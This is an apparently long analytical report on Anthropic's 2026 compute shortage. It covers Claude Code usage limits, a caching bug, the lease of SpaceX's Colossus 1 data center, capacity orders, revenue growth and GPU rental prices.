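- **16 April:** Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. One test later showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

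The March bug also used up people's allowances. Each deletion made the cache useless, so the server had to process the text again in full. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their limits faster than they expected. The bug appeared in the same week as the peak-hour rule, so a subscriber who hit a limit early could not have told which was responsible. Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits on 23 April.

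Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* notes that the weaker version of Claude Code conveniently put less load on the servers. The lower effort setting and the word limits did reduce the load, because both made the model produce fewer tokens. Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's explanation to increase the speculation.

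Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose, and some of the evidence supports it. The March bug made each affected request use more computing power, which a company short of GPUs would not want. Anthropic also restored the high effort default on 7 April, a month before it announced the SpaceX agreement, and gave the newer Opus 4.7 an even higher default. But its denial is about the models, and an unchanged model can give worse answers at a lower effort setting. Anthropic also said it lowered the default to medium in March partly to save tokens, so that users' allowances would last longer.

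Anthropic's explanation may not be complete, either. In Laurenzo's analysis, the decline began in late February, before any of the three changes. In early February, Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 set how much it reasoned about each task, which could account for some of the difference.

### What changed on 6 May

Anthropic announced three changes along with the SpaceX agreement, all effective that day:

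1. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.
2. It removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max accounts.
3. It raised the API rate limits for its Opus models.

The API limits depend on a customer's tier, which rises with usage. *Compute Power Surge Enables Reliable Claude Scaling*, a summary of the announcement, gives the old and new limits in tokens per minute. The software company MindStudio published the same figures for input tokens.

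| Tier | Input before | Input after | Input change | Output before | Output after | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | × 16.7 | 8,000 | 80,000 | × 10 |
| 2 | 450,000 | 2,000,000 | × 4.4 | 90,000 | 200,000 | × 2.2 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 5,000,000 | × 6.3 | 160,000 | 400,000 | × 2.5 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | × 5 | 400,000 | 800,000 | × 2 |

The smallest customers, those in tier 1, gained the most in proportion. They could send almost 17 times as much input as before, compared with five times for tier 4. The old tier 1 limit was a serious obstacle for anyone building agents. If each agent's first request contains 20,000 tokens, as in the earlier example of a developer's day, and none of that text is cached, a customer could not start two agents in the same minute under the old limit but could start 25 under the new one.

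Output limits rose less, to about twice their old level for tiers 2 and 4. Output tokens also take more processing time than input tokens, so the amount of GPU work customers could request grew less than the input limits did.

The free plan and the weekly limits did not change that day, according to This Week in Claude's *SpaceX deal increases usage limits, AWS MCP GA, TrustFall* (2026), so doubling the five-hour limit helped subscribers less than it sounds. If a subscriber's weekly limit had covered ten full five-hour windows, it now covered five of the larger ones. Subscribers could use Claude more in each window, but a heavy user would reach the weekly limit just as soon. Anthropic raised the weekly limits by 50 percent for two months starting a week later, on 13 May, according to VibecodedThis's *Claude Code Weekly Limits Are Up 50%, Backed by SpaceX Compute* (2026).

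None of the three changes let subscribers use their allowances in OpenClaw again, and Enterprise customers who paid for their usage kept doing so.

### Were subscriptions too cheap, or were GPUs too scarce?

Some critics think Anthropic tightened its limits mainly because it was selling subscriptions for much less than they cost to supply. The Next Web called this a "quiet subsidy" and estimated that running OpenClaw for a full day would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, while the most expensive Max plan cost $200 a month.

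Those daily figures are probably far too high for most users. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, a self-described demanding user who had relied on the tool daily put the cost at $25 to $50 a day once Anthropic started charging for it. That is still $750 to $1,500 a month, roughly four to seven times the price of the $200 plan.

Anthropic's own staff gave the critics some support. Avasare wrote that "usage has changed a lot and our current plans weren't built for this", and that Anthropic had designed Max for heavy chat use before Claude Code existed. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, took these remarks in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At as a sign that more changes to subscriptions would follow. The dates also help the critics' case, because Anthropic began moving Enterprise customers to usage-based pricing in November 2025, months before the worst of the shortage. Anthropic also let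 people keep using OpenClaw if they paid more, although an agent needs the same GPUs either way.

But a higher price can also ration GPUs, because each customer who cuts back leaves more capacity for others. The Forrester author found the new cost of OpenClaw unacceptable. Cherny attributed the OpenClaw decision to capacity and said Anthropic was prioritizing people who used its own products and its API.

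Other measures suggest that Anthropic was short of GPUs and not just charging too little. It penalised use in the morning and, for two weeks in March, gave away extra use at night. A subscriber who pays a fixed fee is equally profitable at both times unless GPUs are scarcer in the morning, so a company that only wanted to reduce its losses on subscriptions would not have done this. Anthropic also set tight limits on API customers, which cost it sales because they paid for every token they used. Its chief product officer said on 6 May that API volume had grown 17-fold in a year (Willison, 2026, *Live blog*).

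OpenAI stood to benefit from the argument that Anthropic was short of GPUs. During the dispute over the Pro plan, the engineer in charge of Codex promised to keep it available on OpenAI's free and $20 plans, saying, "We have the compute and efficient models to support it." OpenAI's revenue chief had already called Anthropic's failure to secure enough capacity a "strategic misstep" in a memo that Nolan describes. But OpenAI was economising too, and was closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business products, The Decoder reported.

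The changes of 6 May are the best evidence that Anthropic had limited usage mainly because it was short of GPUs. It doubled the five-hour limits and removed the peak-hour penalty without raising subscription prices. If its main aim had been to stop losing money on heavy users, renting more GPUs would not have given it a reason to let them use more for the same fee.

On 6 May Anthropic relaxed the rules that controlled how many people could use its GPUs at once but kept the cap on how much each subscriber could use in a week, which suggests that cost still mattered. It also had a commercial reason to be generous that day, because it was addressing an audience of developers and OpenAI was courting its customers. Most of the Colossus 1 GPUs could not yet have been in use, so Anthropic must have met the first increase in demand with capacity it already had, perhaps by delaying other work until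 the new GPUs were ready.

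## Why could capacity already on order not fill the gap?

By 6 May 2026, Anthropic had ordered more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1. Little of it was due that spring because suppliers still had to build many of the data centers and chips.

### What Anthropic had ordered

When Anthropic announced the SpaceX agreement, it listed four other large deals. It left out a fifth, an October 2025 order from Google, even though much of it was due in 2026. Some of these deals are for Nvidia GPUs. Others are for Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs, which are AI chips the two companies design themselves.

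| Supplier | Announced | Size | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23 October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | Well over 1 GW in 2026 |
| Fluidstack | 12 November 2025 | $50 billion | Sites opening during 2026 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | 18 November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and up to 1 GW more | No date given |
| Google and Broadcom | 6 April 2026 | 5 GW | From 2027 |
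| Amazon | 20 April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |

The figure for Google's first order comes from Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025). Fluidstack, which builds data centers for AI companies, was working on sites in Texas and New York designed for Claude. Anthropic (2025) expected them to open "throughout 2026". Anthropic (2025) also announced with Microsoft and Nvidia which types of GPU it would use, but not when it would get them.

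Anthropic (2026) at first described the capacity in its Google and Broadcom deal only as "multiple gigawatts". Broadcom told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would provide about 3.5 GW, and that Anthropic's use of it depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Later in April, Google Cloud agreed to supply 5 GW over five years, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google’s $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal*. It is unclear whether the 5 GW includes Broadcom's 3.5 GW. The 5 GW averages 1 GW a year, and none of it was due before 2027.

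Amazon was the only supplier with a delivery date in the June quarter. In April Anthropic said the Amazon deal would bring "meaningful compute in the next three months", mostly Trainium2 chips, but did not say how many megawatts. If Amazon had delivered its 1 GW at a steady pace from 20 April to the end of the year, Anthropic would have gained about 120 MW a month. Colossus 1 offered two and a half times that within one month. Amazon's spring deliveries were probably below that average because it did not expect to supply the newer Trainium3 in large numbers until later in the year.

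Neither Google nor Fluidstack published a quarterly delivery schedule, so they may also have delivered some capacity that spring. Anthropic credited its "other recent compute deals" as well as SpaceX for the higher usage limits of 6 May, so some of the capacity on order had probably arrived by then.

Even the full year's deliveries would have increased capacity more slowly than sales were growing. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Anthropic had about 2 GW of capacity at the beginning of 2026. The Amazon and Google deliveries due that year would have roughly doubled that capacity by December, and Fluidstack and Microsoft would have added an unknown amount. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had already more than tripled by early April.

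### Why new capacity takes so long

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it takes "a year or two" to build or reserve a data center. A supplier can deliver sooner if it has already started building, which is probably how Amazon could promise chips within three months.

Someone has to pay for a data center long before it earns anything. Anthropic mostly rents, so its suppliers and their lenders carry that cost. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the S-1 that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. According to Epoch AI, a long lease helps a supplier borrow because it provides predictable income, and the chips and buildings serve as collateral. Lenders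 still have to decide whether Anthropic, which has grown quickly but has no long record of stable cash flow, will keep paying. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, have helped reassure them.

The site also needs power. A large data center usually needs its own substation, and the grid company may have to strengthen its lines before it can supply hundreds of megawatts. Electrical equipment was scarce in 2026. Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, citing Bloomberg and Zitron, reported that developers were delaying or cancelling roughly half of the data centers due to open in the US, partly because they could not get components. That figure covers the whole country, not just Anthropic's suppliers, but a transformer shortage affects any developer that needs them.

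Waiting for chips can delay a data center even after the building is finished. Anthropic had ordered some chips, including Trainium3 and the next generation of TPUs, that suppliers could not yet deliver in large numbers. There was also little spare supply to buy. Amodei estimated in February that the AI industry would build 10 to 15 GW of capacity in 2026. The roughly 2 GW that Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic for that year would already be 13 to 20 percent of that total.

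Once the chips arrive, technicians install the servers, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and test them. This step can be fairly quick. For example, xAI converted the Colossus 1 building in four months. xAI had finished this work in Memphis by May 2026, so Anthropic could use the GPUs as soon as SpaceX made them available.

### Tenfold growth planned, eightyfold growth seen

Amodei explained the shortage at the developer conference on 6 May. He said Anthropic's first-quarter results, annualised, showed "80x growth per year in revenue and usage". The company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. VentureBeat quoted him as calling the growth "just crazy" and "too hard to handle".

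The remark is easy to misread. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, has Anthropic growing 80-fold in three months, although the article itself correctly describes the rate as annualised. Anthropic would have grown 80-fold only if it had kept up the pace of the March quarter for a whole year. To find the growth in one quarter, take the fourth root:

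80-fold a year: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 times a quarter

10-fold a year: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times a quarter

actual ÷ planned: 3.0 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.7

So after one quarter, revenue was about 1.7 times what tenfold annualized growth would have produced. Anthropic's published run rates fit this account. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and on 6 April it reported that it had passed $30 billion. Annualized growth of 80-fold would have brought the run rate to about $28 billion by that date, compared with $16 billion to $17 billion for tenfold growth.

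If Anthropic had grown at a tenfold pace, it would have reached its end-of-March revenue in late June. Its customers had arrived less than three months early, but even that mattered because its suppliers needed a year or two to add capacity, not a few weeks.

Growth slowed after March, but revenue stayed well above the tenfold path. The table compares that path, starting from $9 billion, with each quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

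| Middle of the quarter | Tenfold path | Quarterly revenue × 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $12 billion | $19 billion | 1.6 |
| Mid-May | $21 billion | $46 billion | 2.2 |
| Mid-August | $38 billion | $68 billion | 1.8 |

The gap was widest around the time of the SpaceX agreement. These ratios may understate how far demand exceeded the plan, because Anthropic could earn revenue only from work it had enough GPUs to do.

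Anthropic had probably ordered too little even for tenfold growth. In February, Amodei told Patel that the company had bought enough to do well if demand was strong, but that "it won't capture the full 10x a year". If it had ordered enough for fivefold growth, for example, demand at the end of March would have been twice what it had planned for.

### Did the need for compute grow as fast as revenue?

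The calculation above measures revenue, and a gap of 1.7 in revenue means the same gap in GPUs only if revenue and GPUs rise at the same rate. Over longer periods they have not grown together. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the industry's computing capacity grew about threefold. If Anthropic's capacity grew at close to the industry's rate, the company was earning much more from each GPU every year.

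Efficiency gains would have helped close the gap only if Anthropic hadn't expected them. It presumably expected to keep getting more out of each GPU and ordered fewer as a result. Gains it had already counted on reduce both the capacity it planned for and the capacity it turned out to need, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

Training matters more, because Anthropic doesn't need to train more models when it gets more customers. Suppose it started the year with capacity for 100 units of work and used half for training. Amodei gave Patel that split as a rough example, not as Anthropic's own figure. If the company planned for tenfold growth over the year, it would have 178 units by the end of March, with 89 for training and 89 for customers. But if customers wanted 150 and training went as planned, Anthropic would need 239 units, or about 1.3 times what it had.

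Subscribers and free users can use more GPU time without paying more. In its Amazon announcement, Anthropic blamed "unprecedented consumer growth" in particular for poor reliability on the free, Pro, Max and Team plans. Subscriptions brought in only about a fifth of revenue in the first half of the year, so revenue growth may understate how much these users added to the load on the GPUs.

Some direct evidence suggests that usage and revenue grew at similar rates. Amodei applied the 80-fold figure to both. API volume grew 17-fold in the year to May, and Anthropic told investors that its June-quarter revenue was at least 14 times that of a year earlier. Neither comparison is exact, because Anthropic didn't define "usage" or "volume", and a long request takes far more computation than a short one.

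Spending on compute is a less useful measure of how much capacity Anthropic added, because the company was also paying higher prices for capacity at short notice. Its compute spending rose 77 percent between the June and September quarters while revenue rose 47 percent, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

This suggests that Anthropic needed roughly a third to 70 percent more capacity than it had planned for at the end of March, and even more if it had ordered too little for tenfold growth. Colossus 1 added about 15 percent to the 2 GW that 22V Research estimated Anthropic had at the start of the year. On these figures, Colossus 1 would have closed less than half of even the smaller gap, so Anthropic must have relied on other measures too.

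### Why Anthropic had not ordered more

In his interview with Patel, three months before the SpaceX agreement, Amodei described the danger of buying too much computing capacity. He supposed that Anthropic's revenue run rate was $10 billion at the start of 2026 and grew tenfold a year, reaching $100 billion by that December and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could order capacity to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue came to "only" $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

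The example is extreme, but the problem is the same with smaller sums. Anthropic has to order capacity at least a year before it knows how many customers it will have, and it owes the money whether they come or not. Amodei thought AI would advance quickly but was much less sure how soon businesses would pay for it. A company that bought capacity for tenfold growth could fail if that growth came a year late or was only fivefold. He accepted "some risk" that Anthropic would have more demand than it could serve.

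He also gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company's finances. The company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. The table keeps revenue at $3 for each dollar of compute used to serve customers and varies only customer demand.

| Compute used for customers | Compute left for training | Revenue | Profit or loss |
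|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

The compute bill is the same in every row, so a company that underestimates demand makes more money but has less capacity for research, while one that overestimates demand can train better models but may lose money. Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic might make a profit in 2026 if its revenue grew fast enough.

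The model omits customers who quit because the service is slow or keeps failing, as some Anthropic customers did that spring. It also assumes the company can move capacity freely between research and serving customers.

### Critics of cautious buying

Patel thought Amodei's caution was inconsistent with his other predictions. If Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, Patel argued, Anthropic should want as much compute as it could get. Such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, he said, and could do AI research itself if customers were slow to adopt it. Amodei replied that even a cleverly designed drug still has to go through trials and reach patients, and that a company could go bankrupt while it waited. When Patel asked whether Anthropic was "systematically underinvesting in compute", Amodei said no, and that demand was hard to predict.

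OpenAI criticized Anthropic's computing capacity in an April memo to investors. It estimated that it had 1.9 GW in 2025 and that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, Quartz (2026) reported. According to Futurism, OpenAI expected to have 30 GW by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic planned to have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. This comparison favors OpenAI because its date is three years later.

In February, Amodei had told Patel that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". Kim concluded in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had probably been right to buy more compute, and that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand.

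Anthropic responded by pointing to its new partnerships, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called the Google and Broadcom deal part of a "disciplined approach" to expansion. Neither response addressed the shortage in the spring of 2026, since most of the new capacity would come later. Still, some investors preferred Anthropic's caution. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending.

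If Anthropic had bought as much compute as OpenAI, it would have had 36 percent more capacity, according to OpenAI's own estimates. That would have roughly covered a shortfall of a third, but only about half of a shortfall of 70 percent. Amodei put the cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, so the extra 0.5 GW would have cost $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's run-rate revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

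The critics were right that Anthropic bought too little compute for the demand it got, but it is harder to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen that demand. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and preparing for 80-fold growth would have meant planning for a run rate of $720 billion by the end of 2026. A better criticism is that Anthropic could have bought enough for the tenfold growth it considered possible. By February it knew it hadn't, and new data centers ordered then would have come too late for the spring.

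Anthropic has since ordered far more capacity, and its commitments of all kinds had reached about $895 billion when it amended its S-1 in November. These orders have increased the danger that Amodei described because, as Kahn points out, the company must pay for much of this capacity even if customers leave. Anthropic now tries to limit the risk through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it secures buildings and power early but delays ordering the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

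### Faster ways to find capacity

Anthropic couldn't wait for new data centers, so it got more work out of its GPUs, took some away from training, raised prices and rented from someone else.

Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to different kinds of chip across its suppliers, according to Forlini. It also writes its own compilers, which translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. In an interview summarised in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao said the company can use Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs interchangeably. If one type is busy, Anthropic can move work to another.

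This flexibility helps only if some of the chips are idle some of the time. To close a gap of 70 percent through efficiency alone, Anthropic would have had to get 70 percent more work from every chip within three months, on top of the improvements it already expected. It has reported efficiency gains for the September quarter but has not said how large the spring gains were. Some savings, such as lowering the default effort in Claude Code, also made the product worse for customers. Anthropic reversed that change in April.

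Moving GPUs from training to serving customers can be quick, because much of the same hardware can do both jobs. A source told Axios that Anthropic already scheduled training around the busiest hours. But in the example with 178 units of capacity, serving every customer would leave only 28 units for training instead of the planned 89, a cut of more than two-thirds.

Anthropic could probably have cut back on training for a few weeks, but not for long. Its customers move quickly to new models, so if it had stopped training in the spring, it might have had little new to sell in the autumn. Anthropic has not published how it divided its chips between training and customers during the shortage.

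Anthropic made some companies and OpenClaw users pay more, but for most subscribers it tightened limits and kept the monthly fee the same. A higher fee would have given subscribers who stayed no reason to use Claude less at busy times, because they don't pay per token. It could also have sent customers to OpenAI. Axios reported that OpenAI had already promised to double its own limits when Anthropic reduced usage at peak hours.

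Higher API prices would have discouraged use more directly and raised revenue. But many API customers could leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic was still trying to win their business. It cut prices later in the year, once it had more capacity.

*Google commits up to $40B to Anthropic* (thehuman2ai, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a deal in April with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, but does not give the deal's size. Anthropic could not count on its largest suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for extra capacity at short notice. All three develop their own AI products, and Anthropic warned in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

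In the spring, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI had reserved so much of the best, Axios reported. He was partly right about Colossus 1, where most of the GPUs are H100s rather than newer GB200s. The H100s still suited Anthropic well because Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs, so Anthropic's engineers did not have to adapt it to an unfamiliar kind of chip.

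Short-notice capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the amended S-1, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open.

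## Why was Colossus 1 free, and what did it cost?

SpaceX had a working data center to rent out in May 2026 because it had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own model, Grok. Anthropic needed the site for a different kind of work, and the faults that had hindered SpaceX affected that work much less. Anthropic agreed to pay more than the usual rent for GPUs to get them immediately.

### Slow links and mixed chips

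SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working together, according to *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, Bloomberg, 12 June 2026). Ludlow's unnamed sources said the links from Colossus 1 to the other two sites, more than 10 miles away, were too slow, and that ageing network equipment made this worse. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites mostly used one, Blackwell. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

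Slow links can delay the training of large models. In each training step, every GPU processes some of the data and calculates changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The GPUs then combine their results before starting the next step. SpaceX expects its future models to have several trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the changes to one trillion parameters come to 2 terabytes, which would take 1.6 seconds to send over a link carrying 10 terabits a second. SpaceX has not published the speed of its links, but if each step takes only a few seconds, delays like this leave thousands of GPUs idle.

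The distance also adds delay. A signal takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fibre, compared with a few thousandths of a millisecond inside one building. Some training methods exchange data thousands of times in each step, so these small delays add up.

Mixing chips of different speeds causes a different kind of waiting. Epoch AI's conversion treats a GB200, a Blackwell chip, as about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If both get the same amount of work and the H100 takes one second, the GB200 finishes in about 0.4 seconds and waits about 0.6 seconds for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which draws on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, calls this the straggler effect and presents it as the main fault of Colossus 1.

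Within Colossus 1, though, the loss should have been modest. If all 230,000 GPUs in Epoch AI's estimate ran at the speed of an H100, the site would lose about a sixth of its computing power. In a joint run with the newer sites, the slow H100s would hold back far more Blackwell chips, each of which would lose about 60 percent of its speed. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving faster chips more work, but this complicates the software. Ludlow's account is more convincing because it concerns the attempt to join the three sites.

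SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, seems to conflict with this account. It says xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one that works as a single system. It also gives the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as about 1 GW, so the cluster would seem to include both. Either the two sites worked together better than Ludlow's sources said, or SpaceX described them generously to investors.

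### Why inference could use the same machines

A finished model can run on a small group of GPUs, often within one server or rack, so the 220,000 GPUs don't all have to work in step. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests by itself, and software sends each new request to a group with room for it. A group of H100s may answer more slowly than a group of GB200s, but neither has to wait for the other.

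The GPUs within a group still exchange data constantly, but over short, fast connections. The slow links to other sites hardly matter, because someone who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice another tenth of a millisecond. Older network equipment could still cause problems, such as more frequent failures, but it wouldn't delay the whole site at every step.

The technology news site ActuIA points out that training is limited mainly by how fast a chip can calculate, and inference by how fast it can read its memory. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has larger and faster memory, so the 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1 were worth more to Anthropic than a comparison of calculating speed suggests.

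SpaceX could have used the site to serve its own customers, and may have been doing so. The night before the announcement, xAI told developers that it would shut down several older Grok models on 15 May. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, wondered whether those models had been running at Colossus 1. But Grok probably had too few users to fill the site, while Anthropic had more demand than it had compute to serve. Alderson thinks demand for Grok was well below what SpaceX had expected.

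### What SpaceX said

Musk gave a simpler reason, writing on X that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2". In its first public prospectus, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX described the agreement as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". In the 3 June version, SpaceX no longer called the capacity unused. It said it was renting out "a portion" of its capacity and had enough left to train and run its own models.

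This is compatible with Ludlow's report, because Musk did not say why SpaceX had moved the training. Constantin (2026) wrote in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rented out the site because it couldn't make it work for Grok, not because it had capacity to spare. Both can be true if SpaceX could not combine Colossus 1 with its newer sites and those sites could handle the training alone, which would have left Colossus 1 spare.

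SpaceX also had a financial reason to find a tenant quickly. It was about to go public, and its AI business had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the March quarter on revenue of $818 million. Three months of Anthropic's full rent would be $3.75 billion, more than four times that revenue. Analysts told Fortune that the deal had more to do with the coming prospectus than with Anthropic (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Alderson adds that Musk was in a legal battle with OpenAI and may have wanted to pressure it by helping a competitor.

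### What the 11 percent figure measures

Many accounts of the deal say xAI was using only 11 percent of its computing power. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that 89 percent of the cluster's theoretical capacity was going to waste. The figure is real, but it doesn't mean that 89 percent of the GPUs at Colossus 1 were idle.

It comes from an internal memo by xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, who called the result "embarrassingly low". The memo gave the company's "model FLOPs utilization", the share of the chips' maximum calculating speed that goes into the calculations a model needs. A GPU can be busy all day and still score badly, because time spent waiting for data or for other GPUs counts against it.

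No large company gets close to 100 percent. A researcher at a competitor told The Information that most of xAI's rivals found it hard to pass 40 percent. ActuIA lists 43 percent for Meta's training of Llama 3 and 46 percent for Google's training of PaLM. Still, a training run that takes 30 days at 40 percent would take 109 days at 11 percent on the same GPUs.

The figure covers xAI's whole fleet, which The Information puts at about 500,000 GPUs and ActuIA at about 550,000. Colossus 1 had less than half of them, and its own rate isn't public. Uneven use may also have been part of the problem. According to The Information, researchers often run a burst of training, then use the GPUs less while they study the results. The memo is therefore evidence that xAI had trouble using its GPUs, but it doesn't show how much of that trouble came from Colossus 1.

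It is an even worse guide to what Anthropic could do there, because Anthropic was bringing its own software and wanted the GPUs mainly for inference. Companies often score low on this measure when running inference, even when the chips are serving as many customers as they can.

### The terms in June

According to SpaceX's 3 June filing, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX made the capacity available. The agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking. After an initial three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

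In its first public version of 20 May, which Willison quoted, SpaceX said only that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and did not mention the initial three months.

Musk described a much shorter commitment than three years. On 28 May he called it a 180-day lease in a post on X, with 90 days' notice on either side "thereafter", Rajan reported for Reuters. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and had warned Anthropic that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". In a later post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all.

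Musk's 180 days and the prospectus may describe the same contract. If neither company can give notice for the first three months, and notice then takes 90 days, the lease must last at least about 180 days. Taken literally, however, "thereafter" would mean that notice could begin only after 180 days, for a minimum of about 270. The prospectus is more reliable because SpaceX was legally responsible for its accuracy, and under its terms, the lease could end in early November 2026 at the earliest.

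Anthropic would pay SpaceX around $45 billion over the full term, but the companies had committed to much less. The minimum payment covered the first six months, with four at the full price, totaling $5 billion, and two at a reduced fee that SpaceX did not disclose. That puts the minimum between $5 billion and $7.5 billion, or 11 to 17 percent of the full-term total. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, gives a lower figure of $3.8 billion, but that assumes either company could give notice from the day of signing.

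The short notice period also helped SpaceX with its regulator. US companies generally have to publish any contract their business substantially depends on. On 29 May, the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It argued that either side could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty, and that the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers" because AI computing was so scarce.

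### The price of a GPU for an hour

Companies usually compare the cost of renting GPUs by the hour. An average month has 730 hours, so the full price works out as follows:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

ActuIA's estimate is higher, at about $7.78, because it divides the whole fee by the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and leaves out those at Colossus 2.

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found market rents for an H100 ranging from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies when customers rented without a long commitment. Price indexes give a better idea of what a typical customer paid. The H100 reached a record $2.94 on Ornn's index on 25 May, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported that the B200, the Blackwell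 chip inside a GB200 system, had reached $4.95 by late April, up from $2.31 in early March. At that point, the B200 cost $1.80 more than the H200, which puts the H200 at $3.15.

These prices give a rough estimate of what Anthropic's mix of GPUs would have cost at market rents. The table is based on Epoch AI's count of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1 and on the assumption that all the other GPUs are B200s.

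| GPU | Number | Market rent per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150,000 | $2.94 | $441,000 |
| H200 | 50,000 | $3.15 | $157,500 |
| B200 | 125,000 | $4.95 | $618,750 |
| All | 325,000 | $3.75 on average | $1,217,250 |

On this estimate, Anthropic agreed to pay about 40 percent more than the market rent, or roughly $360 million extra a month. Market rents were unusually high that spring, so the premium over GPU prices earlier in the year was even larger. LeoDex puts one-year contracts for H100s at about $2.35 an hour in March.

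Before SpaceX disclosed the terms, Mirae's analysts had expected a price closer to the market rate. They estimated from hourly rental rates that Colossus 1 could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per GPU-hour.

An index price is an imperfect comparison, however, because nobody could have rented 325,000 GPUs at that price. Supply was so short that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for a cluster to buying drugs. Google's agreement with SpaceX, signed on 5 June, is closer in scale. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, which comes to $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's price. Alderson suspects that Google is getting only GB200s, which would explain part of the difference. Google also owns a large stake in SpaceX, so it may have cared less about the price than an ordinary customer would.

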